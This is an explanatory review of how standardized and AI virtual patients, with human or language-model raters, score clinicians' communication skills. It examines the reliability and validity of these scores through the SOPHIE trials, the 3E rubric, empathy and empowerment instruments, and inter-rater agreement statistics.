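# Standardized and Virtual Patients as Measures of Communication Skill: Reliability and Validity of Their Scores

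## Standardized patients, virtual patients and the uses of their scores

A standardized patient (SP) is a person trained to portray the same case in the same way for every learner, so that teachers and examiners can observe how a student or practicing clinician talks with a patient. Medical schools have worked with SPs since the 1960s. Software can now do much of the same work. A virtual patient is a program that converses as the patient by text, by voice or through an animated avatar. An automated rater, today usually a large language model given a transcript and a scoring form, scores the conversation. A learner may talk with a virtual patient about a cancer diagnosis and receive a single communication score, such as 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. The learner, a course director choosing who needs extra teaching, or an examining board then has to decide what that score shows.

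Hasan, Epstein and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment*, had 59 clinicians and students each hold two conversations with SOPHIE 2.0, a browser-based virtual patient. The mean score, which combines ratings of three communication skills on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.403 in the first conversation and 0.471 in the second. An earlier trial from the same project, reported by Haut, Hasan and colleagues (2025) in *AI Standardized Patient Improves Human Conversations in Advanced Cancer Care*, used people as both patients and raters. Standardized patients played the patient, and each conversation's score was the average of five human ratings on the same 0 to 1 scale. Before any training, the control group averaged 0.59, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a score from the average) of 0.13. The group that was about to train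 with SOPHIE averaged 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.09.

A score of 0.47 is therefore about 0.9 standard deviations below the control group's mean ((0.59 − 0.47) / 0.13) but only about 0.6 below the other group's ((0.52 − 0.47) / 0.09), even though participants were randomly assigned to the groups. Neither comparison shows why the learner scored lower. The learner may communicate less well than those participants did. The automated rater may also be harsher than the human ones, or the virtual patient may have given the learner fewer openings to show skill.

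### How an encounter runs and who rates it

In *The Association of Standardized Patient Educators (ASPE) Standards of Best Practice (SOBP)* (2017), Lewis, Bohnert and colleagues define a standardized patient (SP) as someone who can portray a patient "in realistic and repeatable ways". The SP works from a case, which scripts one patient problem with a backstory, a medical history, a mood, symptoms to simulate and cues to give. The learner reads a short instruction, then talks with the patient until the time runs out. How closely the SP keeps to the script depends on the purpose. In a high-stakes examination, the SP's behavior has to be highly repeatable so that every learner gets an equal chance. In a teaching session, the SP can respond more freely to the learner. Some educators keep the word "simulated" for this looser form.

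An objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) combines several such encounters. All learners pass through the same series of timed stations, each with its own task and scoring form. The form may be a checklist, on which the rater marks whether the learner performed specific behaviors, or a global rating, a judgment of overall quality on a scale such as 1 to 5.

The SP, an examiner in the room or a third-party rater can fill in the rating form. SPs can do so after the learner has left. They know how the learner's words felt to hear, but they had to stay in character while observing. An examiner can mark items during the conversation, and a third-party rater scores a recording and can replay it. Haut and colleagues had the SP and four third-party raters score each of their 102 conversations. The choice of rater matters to the learner. *AI for Clinical Competency Assessment*, a 2026 scoping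 review (a survey that maps the published research on a question) by Zhang, Daniels and colleagues, cites evidence that differences in examiners' strictness account for up to 29% of the variation in scores in some OSCEs.

Both inventions were responses to complaints about older examinations. Howard Barrows, a neurologist at the University of Southern California, introduced the first SP in 1963. UMass Chan Medical School's *Dr. Howard Barrows, MD Introduces World's 1st Standardized Patient* traces the idea to several experiences. In one, a patient at a neurology board examination told Barrows that he had got even with a hostile examinee by moving an abnormal reflex from one side of his body to the other. Barrows then coached an artist's model to play "Patty Dugger", a paraplegic woman with multiple sclerosis, and wrote a checklist on which she recorded what each student did. Medical schools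 around the country wrote to his dean to complain.

Ronald Harden and colleagues in Scotland addressed another weakness of the traditional examination, in which a student's mark depended on which few patients and which two examiners he or she happened to get. In the version that Harden's group described in 1975, students rotated through stations on a hospital ward, spending five minutes at each, and examiners at some stations used a checklist. Gleeson (2026), who was on the Dundee team, recalls in *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins* that colleagues called it a "Structured Exam" until he gave it its current name for his diploma dissertation. The first OSCE ran in Dundee in June 1977, and the acronym first appeared in print in 1979.

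### Three jobs that software can take over

Virtual patients are older than language models. Jiang, Ye and colleagues, in *GenAI-Supported Virtual Patients in Health Care Education* (2026), trace them back to fixed cases on PLATO, an early computer-based teaching system. Later systems ran on rules written by hand. Maicher and colleagues' 2019 virtual patient, which is included in Zhang and colleagues' review, needed about 2,500 rules to get through a typed interview. Rule-based patients are predictable but can handle only questions their designers foresaw. Every study in the review from after 2022 uses a large language model, which composes its replies during the conversation, usually under a prompt that contains a case written by a human expert. The review covers 21 studies of 20 systems, with 15 of the studies dating from 2024 or later. Most of the systems converse in text. Developers intended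 nine of the 20 systems mainly for practice, six for both practice and assessment, and five for assessment alone.

Lewis and colleagues treat portraying a patient, giving feedback and completing an assessment form as "discrete skills", and expect standardized patients to train for each. Software can do any one of the three while people do the others. Zhang and colleagues object that earlier reviews did not distinguish between these jobs, so "AI patient" could mean a program that converses, one that marks, or one that does everything. The distinction matters because the source of error in a score can depend on which jobs the software does.

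When people both play the patient and rate the learner, the main questions are whether different SPs play the case alike and whether different raters would give the same mark. When software rates a conversation between a learner and a human SP, the main question becomes how closely its marks match those of careful human raters. Hicke and colleagues, whose system MedSimAI is in the review, used software to rescore 104 transcripts from a real OSCE, and it gave exactly the human mark in 32.5% of cases.

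Three of the systems in the review use the reverse arrangement, in which software plays the patient and people do the rating. The task can then differ between learners, because a language model may give two of them different answers to the same question, and one may end up with an easier patient.

In the arrangement behind the 0.47, software both plays the patient and rates the learner, so the two sources of error are hard to tell apart. Gin, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *"Crash Test Dummies" for AI-Enabled Clinical Assessment*, point out that such scores rest on separate, often unproven assumptions that the AI patient is consistent and that the AI rater is accurate. A low mark for empathy may mean that the learner ignored the patient's distress or that the virtual patient never showed any. Their statistical model therefore leaves an item out of the score when the conversation gave the learner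 no chance to show the behavior.

One way to separate the two is to run the same scenarios with people and with software in each role. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) did this on 60 scenarios, though the "clinician" being tested was a language model. In the human version, 32 psychiatrists played the patients, and 15 other psychiatrists scored the transcripts without knowing which model had produced them. In the simulated tests, software played the patients and scored the transcripts. The team also repeated its main simulated comparison using another company's model as the rater, which is sensible when the clinician and the rater come from the same family of models.

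Feedback changes what the next score measures. Hasan and colleagues' participants received personalized feedback between their two conversations. The rise from 0.403 to 0.471 could reflect learning, but also familiarity with the interface, a better idea of what earns points on the scoring form, or an easier second case. The study had no group that went without practice or feedback, so it cannot separate these explanations. Measuring the stability of a learner's score requires comparing conversations with no coaching in between.

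### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a score stays the same when only irrelevant conditions change. A kitchen scale that shows 500, 430 and 560 grams for the same bag of flour is unreliable, and a single reading from it can't be trusted much. For communication scores, the irrelevant conditions include who did the rating and on which day. Lewis and colleagues ask programs that run high-stakes examinations to verify two kinds of consistency. Inter-rater reliability means that a learner would get the same score from different SPs. Intra-rater reliability, or repeatability, means that the same SP would give an identical performance the same score at another time.

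Validity concerns whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation or use of a score. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, illustrate this with the prostate-specific antigen (PSA) blood test. The test is highly reliable and its results are strongly associated with prostate cancer, but doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening healthy men. PSA levels are often high in men without cancer, who then undergo needless biopsies, and treating the cancers that screening finds often fails to help the patient. The same test is a useful marker of the disease after diagnosis and treatment. A test is therefore valid only for particular uses, and readers learn little from the statement that an instrument "has been validated" unless they know the learners, setting and decision involved.

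Developers of automated raters usually report how well the software's marks agree with human marks. These definitions limit what such agreement can prove. Gin and colleagues object that agreement with humans is not itself a standard of measurement, because human raters can be inconsistent and because two raters can agree perfectly about one conversation that is a poor sample of what the learner can do.

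### From a conversation to a decision: Kane's argument

The measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed treating validity as an argument, a chain of inferences that leads from an observed performance to a decision about a person. Each inference could fail, and each needs its own evidence. Cook and Hatala list four: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. This scheme is standard in medical education, although Dai, Vu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Expanding Kane's argument-based validity framework* that it has limitations, including in what each inference covers.

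Scoring converts the conversation into the 0.47. The score's accuracy depends on whether the form lists the behaviors that matter and whether the rater marked them correctly. The automated rater in Hasan and colleagues' study worked from a transcript alone, whereas third-party raters of a recording can also hear the learner's tone and see the learner's face. If all 18 items on the form carried equal weight, wrongly rating one item at the top of its scale instead of the bottom would change the total by 1/18, or about 0.06, nearly as much as the 0.068 difference between the participants' two conversations.

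If 0.47 is a fair mark for this conversation, the next step is generalization, the claim that the learner would score about the same with other cases of the same kind and other raters. SOPHIE 2.0 has 24 scenarios, from cardiology to neonatology, and a learner's performance in one gives no direct evidence about the other 23. Evidence for generalization comes from how the test samples its cases, how many it uses, and statistics on how much scores vary between cases and raters. The former Step 2 Clinical Skills test for United States medical licensing used 12 encounters of 15 minutes each.

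Extrapolation is the inference from test scores to performance in the clinic. Cook and Hatala observe that educators usually want to know how people would perform in real life rather than in a simulation. The best evidence would compare simulation scores with measures of the same people's work with actual patients. Weaker evidence compares groups that ought to differ. Hasan and colleagues report that the 16 participants with earlier communication training averaged 0.468 and the 43 without it averaged 0.426. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is smaller than the rise that all participants showed between one conversation and the next, and people with such training may differ from those without it in other ways.

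The last step is the decision, and the evidence it needs depends on the stakes. If the 0.47 only prompts a learner to practice again, a mistake wastes half an hour. If it keeps someone from graduating, Cook and Hatala would ask for more and better evidence at every step, including evidence about the consequences of the decision. The score also doesn't determine where the pass mark should be. A school that set it at 0.50 would fail this learner, but it would also fail the average participant in the second round of Hasan and colleagues' study, where two thirds of the participants were physicians or other practicing clinicians. That might mean that many clinicians communicate badly or, equally, that the pass mark is wrong for this rater.

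Cook and Hatala advise starting with the assumption most likely to fail, because plentiful evidence for one assumption does not support the others. Research on AI patients has mostly collected the evidence that is easiest to get. Of the 21 studies in Zhang and colleagues' review, 18 examined whether the system was feasible, usable or realistic in its answers, and 16 examined the accuracy or reliability of its scores. Eight measured learning or included a controlled comparison, and two reported on a system in regular use.

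## Turning empathy and patient empowerment into something that can be scored

The scoring step in Kane's argument needs a form that lists the right behaviors, and these are hard to specify for communication. Examiners can agree fairly easily on what a correctly taken blood pressure looks like, but "empathy" and "patient empowerment" each cover several different things. Two respectable instruments can give the same clinician very different marks because one measures what the clinician feels and the other measures what the patient notices.

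### Empathy as felt, shown and perceived

Researchers who want to measure empathy have to choose between what the clinician feels, what the clinician says and does, and how the patient perceives it, because each requires answers from a different person. For example, a surgeon may feel deep sympathy for a frightened patient and say nothing about it. A tired resident may feel very little but still name the patient's fear and wait for an answer, and the patient may find this kind or think it was memorized.

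The best-known instrument for measuring clinicians' empathy is the Jefferson Scale of Empathy, from Jefferson Medical College. Students or clinicians rate how far they agree with 20 statements about patient care. Many concern the importance of understanding a patient's feelings and point of view, so a high total shows that the respondent believes in empathy, which isn't quite the same as feeling it during a particular conversation. Nobody observes the respondents at work, and they can usually tell which answers look good.

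The Empathic Communication Coding System measures empathy as behavior. A trained coder works from a recording and marks each point at which the patient creates an opening by voicing an emotion or describing a difficulty or progress. The coder then rates the clinician's reply from 0 to 6. Denying what the patient said scores 0, a perfunctory "uh-huh" scores 1, an explicit acknowledgment scores 3, and sharing the feeling or describing a similar experience scores 6. If the patient offers no openings, the coder has nothing to score, which matters when the patient is software.

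The third kind of evidence comes from patients. In the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure, which originated in Scottish general practice, patients rate the consultation they have just had on ten points, such as feeling at ease and being listened to. The Jefferson Scale of Patient Perceptions of Physician Empathy is similar but has five statements.

Researchers who measure empathy through behavior do not always agree on which behaviors count. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) describes an automated coach that scores conversations on six techniques. Three are validating emotions, paraphrasing to show understanding, and encouraging the other person to say more. The other three are avoiding unsolicited advice, talk centered on oneself, and dismissing the other person's emotions. Suppose a clinician tells a newly diagnosed patient,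 "I lost my mother to this disease, and I remember how frightened we were." A rater correctly applying the Empathic Communication Coding System could give that reply the top score, while a rater correctly applying the six techniques might mark it down as self-oriented.

Harik, King and Yaneva take another behavioral approach in *Automated Scoring of Communication Skills in Physician-Patient Interaction*. Their software looks for communicative behaviors, such as acknowledgment, empathy and clarity, in transcribed replies from learner physicians. It reached a mean F1 score of 0.94 across eight clinical scenarios. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true instances that are found, and a perfect score is 1. The result shows that the software can find what the scoring framework defines as empathy, but not whether patients would recognize it as empathy.

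A simulated encounter complicates all three meanings. Clinicians know that the patient is not ill, so some may show less empathy than they would on a ward, and others may perform it more freely. In the exit survey that Hasan and colleagues gave to users of SOPHIE 2.0, 69% said they had felt genuine empathy for the virtual patient. Only 47% disagreed that it was hard to feel real empathy for an AI patient, and the same share disagreed that the lack of feeling made empathy harder to express. Yet 86% thought that empathy can be taught, and the corresponding question in the earlier SOPHIE trial was about the *appearance* of being empathetic. If the respondents are right, a training program can raise shown empathy without changing felt empathy, so a score for shown empathy should not be used to judge the learner's character. Studies that compare self-reported with observed empathy often find weak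 correlations, which also suggests that felt and shown empathy can differ.

An SP's rating falls somewhere between the second and third meanings, because the SP was the person the clinician spoke to but is an actor with a rating form, not someone who has just learned that they are dying. In Haut and colleagues' SOPHIE trial, only one of the five ratings behind each score came from an SP.

### Empowerment as control and as invitation

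Empowerment can similarly mean either that the patient leaves with a greater sense of control over the illness than before, or that the clinician acted in ways that let the patient take part.

The Patient Enablement Instrument measures empowerment as a state of the patient. After a consultation, patients answer six questions, including whether they feel better able to cope with life, understand and cope with their illness, and keep themselves healthy. An SP can't sensibly fill it in, because the SP has no illness to cope with and isn't changed by the consultation. The questions also fit some conditions better than others. A patient who has just heard that her cancer is incurable may be well prepared to make decisions and still not feel more able to keep herself healthy.

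With the OPTION scale (short for "observing patient involvement"), a trained observer scores the clinician's behavior on 12 items about shared decisions. These include whether the clinician said that a decision was needed, listed the options, explained their advantages and drawbacks, and explored what the patient preferred. A patient may still feel overwhelmed after a clinician does all of this, or feel capable after seeing a reassuring, directive doctor who offered no choice.

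| What it captures | Instrument | Who supplies the answers | Items and range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's attitude to empathy | Jefferson Scale of Empathy | The clinician | 20 items, total 20 to 140 |
| Empathic behavior | Empathic Communication Coding System | A trained coder | Each reply to an opening, 0 to 6 |
| Empathy as the patient perceives it | CARE measure | The patient | 10 items, total 10 to 50 |
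| Empathy as the patient perceives it | Jefferson Scale of Patient Perceptions of Physician Empathy | The patient | 5 items, total 5 to 35 |
| Patient's sense of control | Patient Enablement Instrument | The patient | 6 items, total 0 to 12 |
| Invitation to share decisions | OPTION | A trained observer | 12 items, rescaled to 0 to 100 |

The boundary between empathy and patient empowerment is unsettled. Two of the ten items on the CARE measure, an empathy scale, are about helping the patient take control and making a plan together, and a third is about explaining things clearly. If the same patients completed an empathy scale and an empowerment scale, their total scores would therefore probably correlate, partly because the scales share content.

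Software developers have often started with what a computer can count. For the SOPHIE pilot, Haut, Wohn and colleagues (2023), in *Validating a virtual human and automated feedback system for training doctor-patient communication*, measured empowerment by the number of questions the clinician asked, the number of open-ended ones, and the balance of speaking time. For empathy they combined three measures. The first was the share of personal pronouns, which earlier work had linked to better patient ratings. The second was the average empathy value of the words used, taken from a dictionary that rates about 10,000 words from 1 to 7. The third was the rise and fall of positive emotion over the conversation, compared with an ideal that starts high, dips after the bad news and recovers. The team acknowledged that word averages miss whole statements, where most empathy is likely to occur.

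Learners found the empathy measures less useful than other feedback on their speech. On a 1-to-5 scale, they rated the positive-emotion graph 2.8 and the empathy words 3.1, compared with 4.2 for the reading level of their speech and 4.0 for their speaking rate. The developers later dropped the pronoun and emotion measures because they lacked contextual accuracy, but kept the question counts. A high count isn't always good, because ten questions in a row can feel like an interrogation, but a learner who asked only three can see what to change.

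### The 3E rubric

The score of 0.47 comes from a different instrument, a form on which people or a language model give numerical ratings to 18 statements about the clinician. Haut and colleagues based it on MVP (medical situation, values, plan), a framework for serious-illness conversations. The University of Rochester teaches MVP along with three skills, Empower, Be Explicit and Empathize (the "3E").

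Empower has seven statements. The first six cover whether the clinician drew out the patient's main concerns in the first five minutes, asked permission to discuss the prognosis, asked how much the patient wanted to know, had the patient say back what he or she had understood, encouraged questions, and gave the patient several chances to talk. The seventh is "Overall, I thought the participant was empowering." Be Explicit has six statements, on describing the medical situation plainly, giving an accurate prognosis, using clear language, using jargon (which counts against the clinician), not lecturing, and an overall judgment. Empathize has five, on general empathy, empathetic language, well-placed silence, validation of the patient's emotions, and overall alignment with the patient's emotional state.

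For each skill, the researchers add up one rater's points, divide by the maximum possible, and average the result over the five raters:

score = average over raters of (points given ÷ maximum points possible)

The overall score applies the same calculation to all 18 statements. According to the note under the item list in the trial's 2025 preprint, the three overall statements are scored from 1 to 10 and the other 15 from 1 to 5. If so, the numbers are as follows.

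| Skill | Statements | Maximum points | Lowest possible score | Share of points from the overall statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empower | 7 | 40 | 7/40 = 0.175 | 25% |
| Be Explicit | 6 | 35 | 6/35 = 0.171 | 29% |
| Empathize | 5 | 30 | 5/30 = 0.167 | 33% |
| All three | 18 | 105 | 18/105 = 0.171 | 29% |

Suppose a clinician receives 4, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5 on the six specific Empower statements and 5 out of 10 on the overall one. The score is 21/40 = 0.525. If the rater had liked the conversation better and given an 8 overall, with the same specific ratings, the score would have been 0.60. To gain as much from asking permission, the clinician would have to go from 1 to 4 on that statement.

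The lowest possible score is about 0.17, not zero, so a score of 0.47 lies only about 36% of the way from the worst possible result to the best ((0.47 − 0.171) / (1 − 0.171)). Researchers could instead use min-max scaling, which subtracts the minimum first and would lower the Empower example above from 0.525 to 14/33, or 0.42.

The preprint is inconsistent on both points. Its statistical methods section describes the total as a sum of 18 questions rated 1 to 5, which would put the floor at 0.20 and cut the overall statement's share of Empower from a quarter to a seventh. According to a figure caption, the team normalized scores by the minimum and maximum, but the formula divides by the maximum alone. *Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills* (Haut, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, repeats the formula and lists the statements in a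 supplementary table. Anyone comparing new scores with the trial's would need to determine the item scales from that supplement, or from the 506 individual ratings that the team released, before relying on differences of a few hundredths.

The choice of statements matters more than the arithmetic. The preprint defines Empower as ensuring the patient's autonomy, tailoring communication and sharing decisions, but none of the seven Empower statements mentions treatment options, what the patient values or a decision. The pilot version had a statement about helping the patient plan which family members to tell and when, but the trial version does not. A high Empower score is evidence that the clinician checked the patient's readiness and left room to talk, which overlaps with only part of what an OPTION observer looks for.

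In Be Explicit, three of the six statements concern jargon or euphemism, so a clinician can lose points three times for a single lapse into technical language. Some statements also fit some conversations badly. In a sample transcript from the trial's preprint, the virtual patient asks the doctor to be honest and tell her how long she has left. It would be odd to then ask her permission to discuss the prognosis. But if a clinician just answered her, a rater who applied the form literally would give a 1 both for asking permission and for asking how much she wanted to know. The clinician would lose 8 of the 40 Empower points, which lowers the Empower score by 0.20 and the overall score by 0.076. That overall loss is larger than the average SOPHIE 2.0 user's gain between two conversations.

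The problem grows when the form is used outside the setting it was designed for. Its wording refers to cancer that has spread and to a prognosis of less than a year. Hasan and colleagues use a questionnaire from the trial to score 24 scenarios, including dental care and primary care, where there may be no grave prognosis to share. Between conversations, users of SOPHIE 2.0 improved by 0.083 on Empower and 0.107 on Empathize, but by only 0.014 on Be Explicit, a gain that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that learners need more targeted practice in being explicit or that the automated rater scores this skill less accurately. A poor fit between the Be Explicit statements and some of the cases could also explain the result. Silence is a separate problem, because the automated rater works from a transcript, which doesn't record silences unless it includes timings.

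In the pilot, the rubric's designers listed the lack of formal validation of their rating scales as a limitation. They had written their own scales because they found no existing one that suited the experiment and because they wanted to measure the behaviors that SOPHIE gives feedback on. Haut and colleagues called the rubric "validated" in the abstract they submitted to the journal in February 2026, but the published abstract instead describes it as based on an established training framework. In the article itself, they say they meant the rubric to capture improvement within a participant, "not to define an ideal level of performance" or to estimate clinical competence in a population. They also say they know of no widely established benchmark scores for serious-illness communication.

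The restriction is sensible because many defects of a scale cancel out when the same people rate the same clinician twice. If a rater is harsh both times, the harshness disappears from the difference between the ratings, as does the scale's nonzero floor. A missing statement about treatment options does little harm to a trial in which both groups learn and practice the skills that the form does cover. These defects can still distort a comparison between two clinicians with different raters or different cases, or a judgment that 0.47 is too low. Hasan and colleagues' comparison of people with and without communication training is between different people, so the evidence from the trial does not support it by itself.

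### Checklists and global ratings

The 3E form combines checklist items with global ratings. Asking how much the patient wants to know is a checklist behavior, while "The participant was generally empathetic" is effectively a global rating. If the scales run from 1 to 5 and 1 to 10, general empathy, empathetic language and the overall statement together account for 20 of the 30 Empathize points. The pilot relied even more on general impressions. Its 16 behavior items each added at most one point to the average total, while four overall ratings averaged between 5 and 6 points each. By my calculation from the published means, those four ratings account for 21.5 of the control group's 29.6 points.

 

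Checklists and global ratings favor different clinicians. A checklist rewards thoroughness, since every listed question counts whether or not it helped. A global rating can reflect timing, fluency and judgment, but only if the rater can recognize them. The psychiatrist Brian Hodges and colleagues at the University of Toronto tested the difference in 1999 with 14 medical students in clinical training, 14 family medicine residents and 14 practicing family physicians. Each held two 15-minute interviews with standardized patients, and an examiner filled in both a checklist of interview content and a global rating. The practicing physicians got the best global ratings and the worst checklist scores.

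The usual explanation is that experts skip steps. Read, Bell and colleagues (2015), in *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine*, cite earlier work in which advanced trainees took shortcuts and moved quickly to an endpoint, which loses them marks on a form that lists each step. Conversely, they note that a student who fumbles and repeats a task until it succeeds earns the same "yes" as one who does it smoothly the first time.

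In one experiment, 12 raters each watched videos of 12 veterinary students at four stations, which included putting a halter on a cow and suturing skin, and scored every performance first with a checklist and then with a global scale. In the six experienced raters' scores, differences between students accounted for 12% of the variation with checklists and 25% with global scales. Differences between stations accounted for 42% with checklists and 10% with global scales, so checklist scores depended heavily on which task the student was doing. Reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.76 for the experienced raters' checklist scores and 0.86 for their global scores. For the six novices, it was 0.42 and 0.70.

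Every rater in that study completed the checklist first, which may have improved the global rating that followed. Glenn Regehr and colleagues had tested this possibility earlier with 53 surgery residents at eight stations. At each station, one surgeon used a checklist and then a global scale, while another used only the global scale. The global ratings were more consistent across stations than the checklist scores and better separated senior from junior residents, and completing a checklist first did not improve them. *The risks of thoroughness* also kept the two methods separate. Examiners scored 39 students with checklists and another 57 with a single global rating per station. Read and colleagues report that it found global ratings at least as reliable as checklist scores.

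Defenders of checklists can point to a 2015 review of 45 simulation studies by Jonathan Ilgen and colleagues, in which raters agreed with each other about equally well using checklists (0.81) and global ratings (0.78). Global ratings were more consistent from station to station, however (0.80 against 0.69). Most of the studies concerned surgery, endoscopy, resuscitation or anesthesia, so they are weaker evidence about conversations than Hodges's interviews are.

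Yes/no scoring may also be part of the problem. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, raters scored 45 physicians using a checklist with five points per item. Like the global scale, the checklist separated levels of expertise, but its scores were more reliable and it could show which part of the examination a physician got wrong. For some tasks, such as surgical scrubbing, a skipped step is simply an error because it can contaminate a wound. *Reliability and Discriminant Validity of a Checklist for Surgical Scrubbing* describes a 22-item form on which raters agreed almost perfectly and experts outscored novices.

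Breaking bad news only partly resembles scrubbing. Giving an accurate prognosis is close to a required step, but the right moment for silence depends on the patient. Global ratings have a drawback here too. Read and colleagues warn that a rater's reaction to a candidate's age, appearance or gender can influence an overall impression more easily than a mark for an observable act.

Many designers therefore try a middle way, a scale with a written description of each level. The 3E statement "The participant was generally empathetic" has no such descriptions, so raters must decide for themselves how a 3 differs from a 4. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) includes a 1 to 5 item on empathy and rapport that describes all five levels. At level 5, the clinician names the emotion, normalizes the experience, affirms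 the patient's effort and avoids blame. At level 2, the attempts at empathy are generic and the clinician misses chances to affirm. Two raters could easily disagree between levels 3 and 4, because a 3 allows "occasional lapses" and a 4 allows "minor lapses".

Clear descriptions do not guarantee that scores will separate learners. *A Behaviourally Anchored Checklist for Mental Health Occupational Therapy Intake Interviews* (Nakamura, Mori and colleagues, 2026) scores professional and relational attitude on four items, each with described levels from 0 to 2. Two therapists used the form to rate 60 Japanese students, each of whom interviewed one SP for five minutes. The average difference between the therapists' totals was 0.18 points out of 32. But both therapists' median attitude score was 8 out of 8 in all three scenarios. Such a form can identify the rare student who is rude or cold, but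 it gives almost no information about which of the others are better with patients.

### When separate scores move together

A form with three subscales implies that the three skills are distinct. If raters can't tell them apart, they may be forming one general impression and applying it to all the items, which psychologists call a halo effect. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, instructors scored 144 trainees on a checklist, a nine-item competency scale, and a global performance scale. Competency scores correlated 0.85 with global scores but only 0.13 with checklist scores, so rating the nine competencies seems to have added little to the overall impression. Global scores did correlate with a knowledge test, though weakly (0.27, compared with 0.14 for the checklist).

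The SOPHIE trial shows a similar pattern. Scores on the three skills rose by 0.06, 0.05 and 0.07 in the control group, and by 0.17, 0.13 and 0.14 in the SOPHIE group. Before training, the SOPHIE group scored lower than the control group on all three.

The standard deviations in Haut and colleagues' preprint allow a rough check. Before training, the control group's were 0.14 for Empower, 0.11 for Be Explicit and 0.16 for Empathize. The overall score is a weighted average of the three, with weights of 40/105, 35/105 and 30/105. If the skills were unrelated, the spread of the overall score would be

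√((0.381 × 0.14)² + (0.333 × 0.11)² + (0.286 × 0.16)²) ≈ 0.08.

If the three skills were perfectly correlated, the figure would be the plain weighted sum, about 0.14. The reported figure is 0.13, which implies an average correlation of nearly 0.9. For the SOPHIE group, the figure would be 0.06 with no correlation and 0.10 with perfect correlation, so the reported 0.09 implies a correlation of about 0.6. Both estimates are loose because the published figures are rounded to two decimals, but neither group's scores look like three independent measurements.

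A halo effect is only one explanation. Clinicians who listen well may also explain well, and all participants had watched the same video about all three skills. The statements also overlap, so a clinician who talks without pause fails both the Be Explicit statement about not lecturing and the Empower statement about giving the patient chances to talk.

Researchers could use the released ratings to separate these explanations with a method that Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959. Researchers would compare the correlation between two raters' scores for the same skill, such as Empathize, with the correlation between one rater's scores for two different skills, such as Empathize and Empower. If a rater's Empathize scores correlate more strongly with that rater's own Empower scores than with another rater's Empathize scores, the rater's general impression accounts for much of the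 scores.

Until someone runs that comparison, the overall 3E score has better support than the differences between its parts. A course director could reasonably use the overall score to see whether a learner has improved after practice. A 0.05 difference between subscales would not justify telling the learner to work on empathy and leave clarity alone.

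## Measuring how far human raters agree

The overall 3E score averages five people's ratings, so its value depends on whether they judge by the same standard. Two raters can rank learners in a different order, or they can agree on the order while one marks every learner a point lower, a consistent difference called severity (the opposite is leniency). Some agreement statistics reflect both kinds of disagreement and others reflect only one, so a reliability of 0.88 means little unless the reader knows which statistic was used.

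### Percent agreement and kappa

The simplest statistic is the percentage of performances to which two raters give the same mark. It can be high partly because raters would often agree by chance. Suppose two raters watch 100 learners and record whether each one asked permission before discussing the prognosis. Both mark "done" for 85 learners and "not done" for 5. They disagree on the other 10, with each rater marking "done" for five of them. They agree 90% of the time, but each rater marked "done" for 90 learners, and two people assigning marks at random in those proportions would agree on about 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

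Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each rater had marked "done" for only half the learners and they had still disagreed on ten, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. Kappa is lower in the first case because nearly every learner passed the item, so a low kappa partly reflects how the learners performed.

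On a scale with more than two points, plain kappa penalizes a disagreement between 4 and 5 as much as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Linear weights increase the penalty in proportion to the gap between ratings, while quadratic weights increase it with the square of the gap. The choice of weights can change the result substantially, as the next example shows.

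### Correlation, average error and the intraclass correlation

Suppose rater A gives five learners 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on an item that runs from 1 to 10, and rater B gives the same learners 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The two raters never give the same mark, so percent agreement is zero and plain kappa is slightly negative. Weighted kappa is 0.80 with quadratic weights but only 0.44 with linear ones.

The Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores is 1.00, because it measures only how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. B could mark everyone five points higher, or use twice as much of the scale, and the correlation would not change. The mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between the two raters' scores, is one point. It reflects the difference in severity, but whether one point matters depends on how much the learners differ from each other.

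The intraclass correlation (ICC) builds in that comparison. It splits the variation in scores into a part due to differences between learners, a part due to differences in rater severity, and a leftover part, which includes disagreements about particular learners. For one rater,

ICC for absolute agreement = learners ÷ (learners + severity + leftover)

ICC for consistency = learners ÷ (learners + leftover)

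In the example, the variance between learners is 2.5, and the variance between the raters' averages of 3 and 4 is 0.5. There is no residual variance, because B always scores exactly one point higher. The ICC for absolute agreement is 2.5 / 3.0, or 0.83. If B instead scored two points higher, the variance between the raters' averages would rise to 2.0 and the ICC for absolute agreement would fall to 2.5 / 4.5, or 0.56. The ICC for consistency is 1.00 in both cases.

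Reliability can be calculated either for one rater or for the average of several. The average form divides the severity and leftover parts of the variance by the number of raters, so it is always at least as high as the single-rater form. For two raters one point apart, the average form gives 2.5 / 2.75, or 0.91.

| Statistic | B one point higher | B two points higher | After rescaling each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1 |
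|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Plain kappa | −0.19 | −0.14 | 1.00 |
| Weighted kappa (quadratic) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean absolute error | 1 point | 2 points | 0 |
| ICC, consistency, one rater | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ICC, absolute agreement, one rater | 0.83 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| ICC, absolute agreement, average of two | 0.91 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

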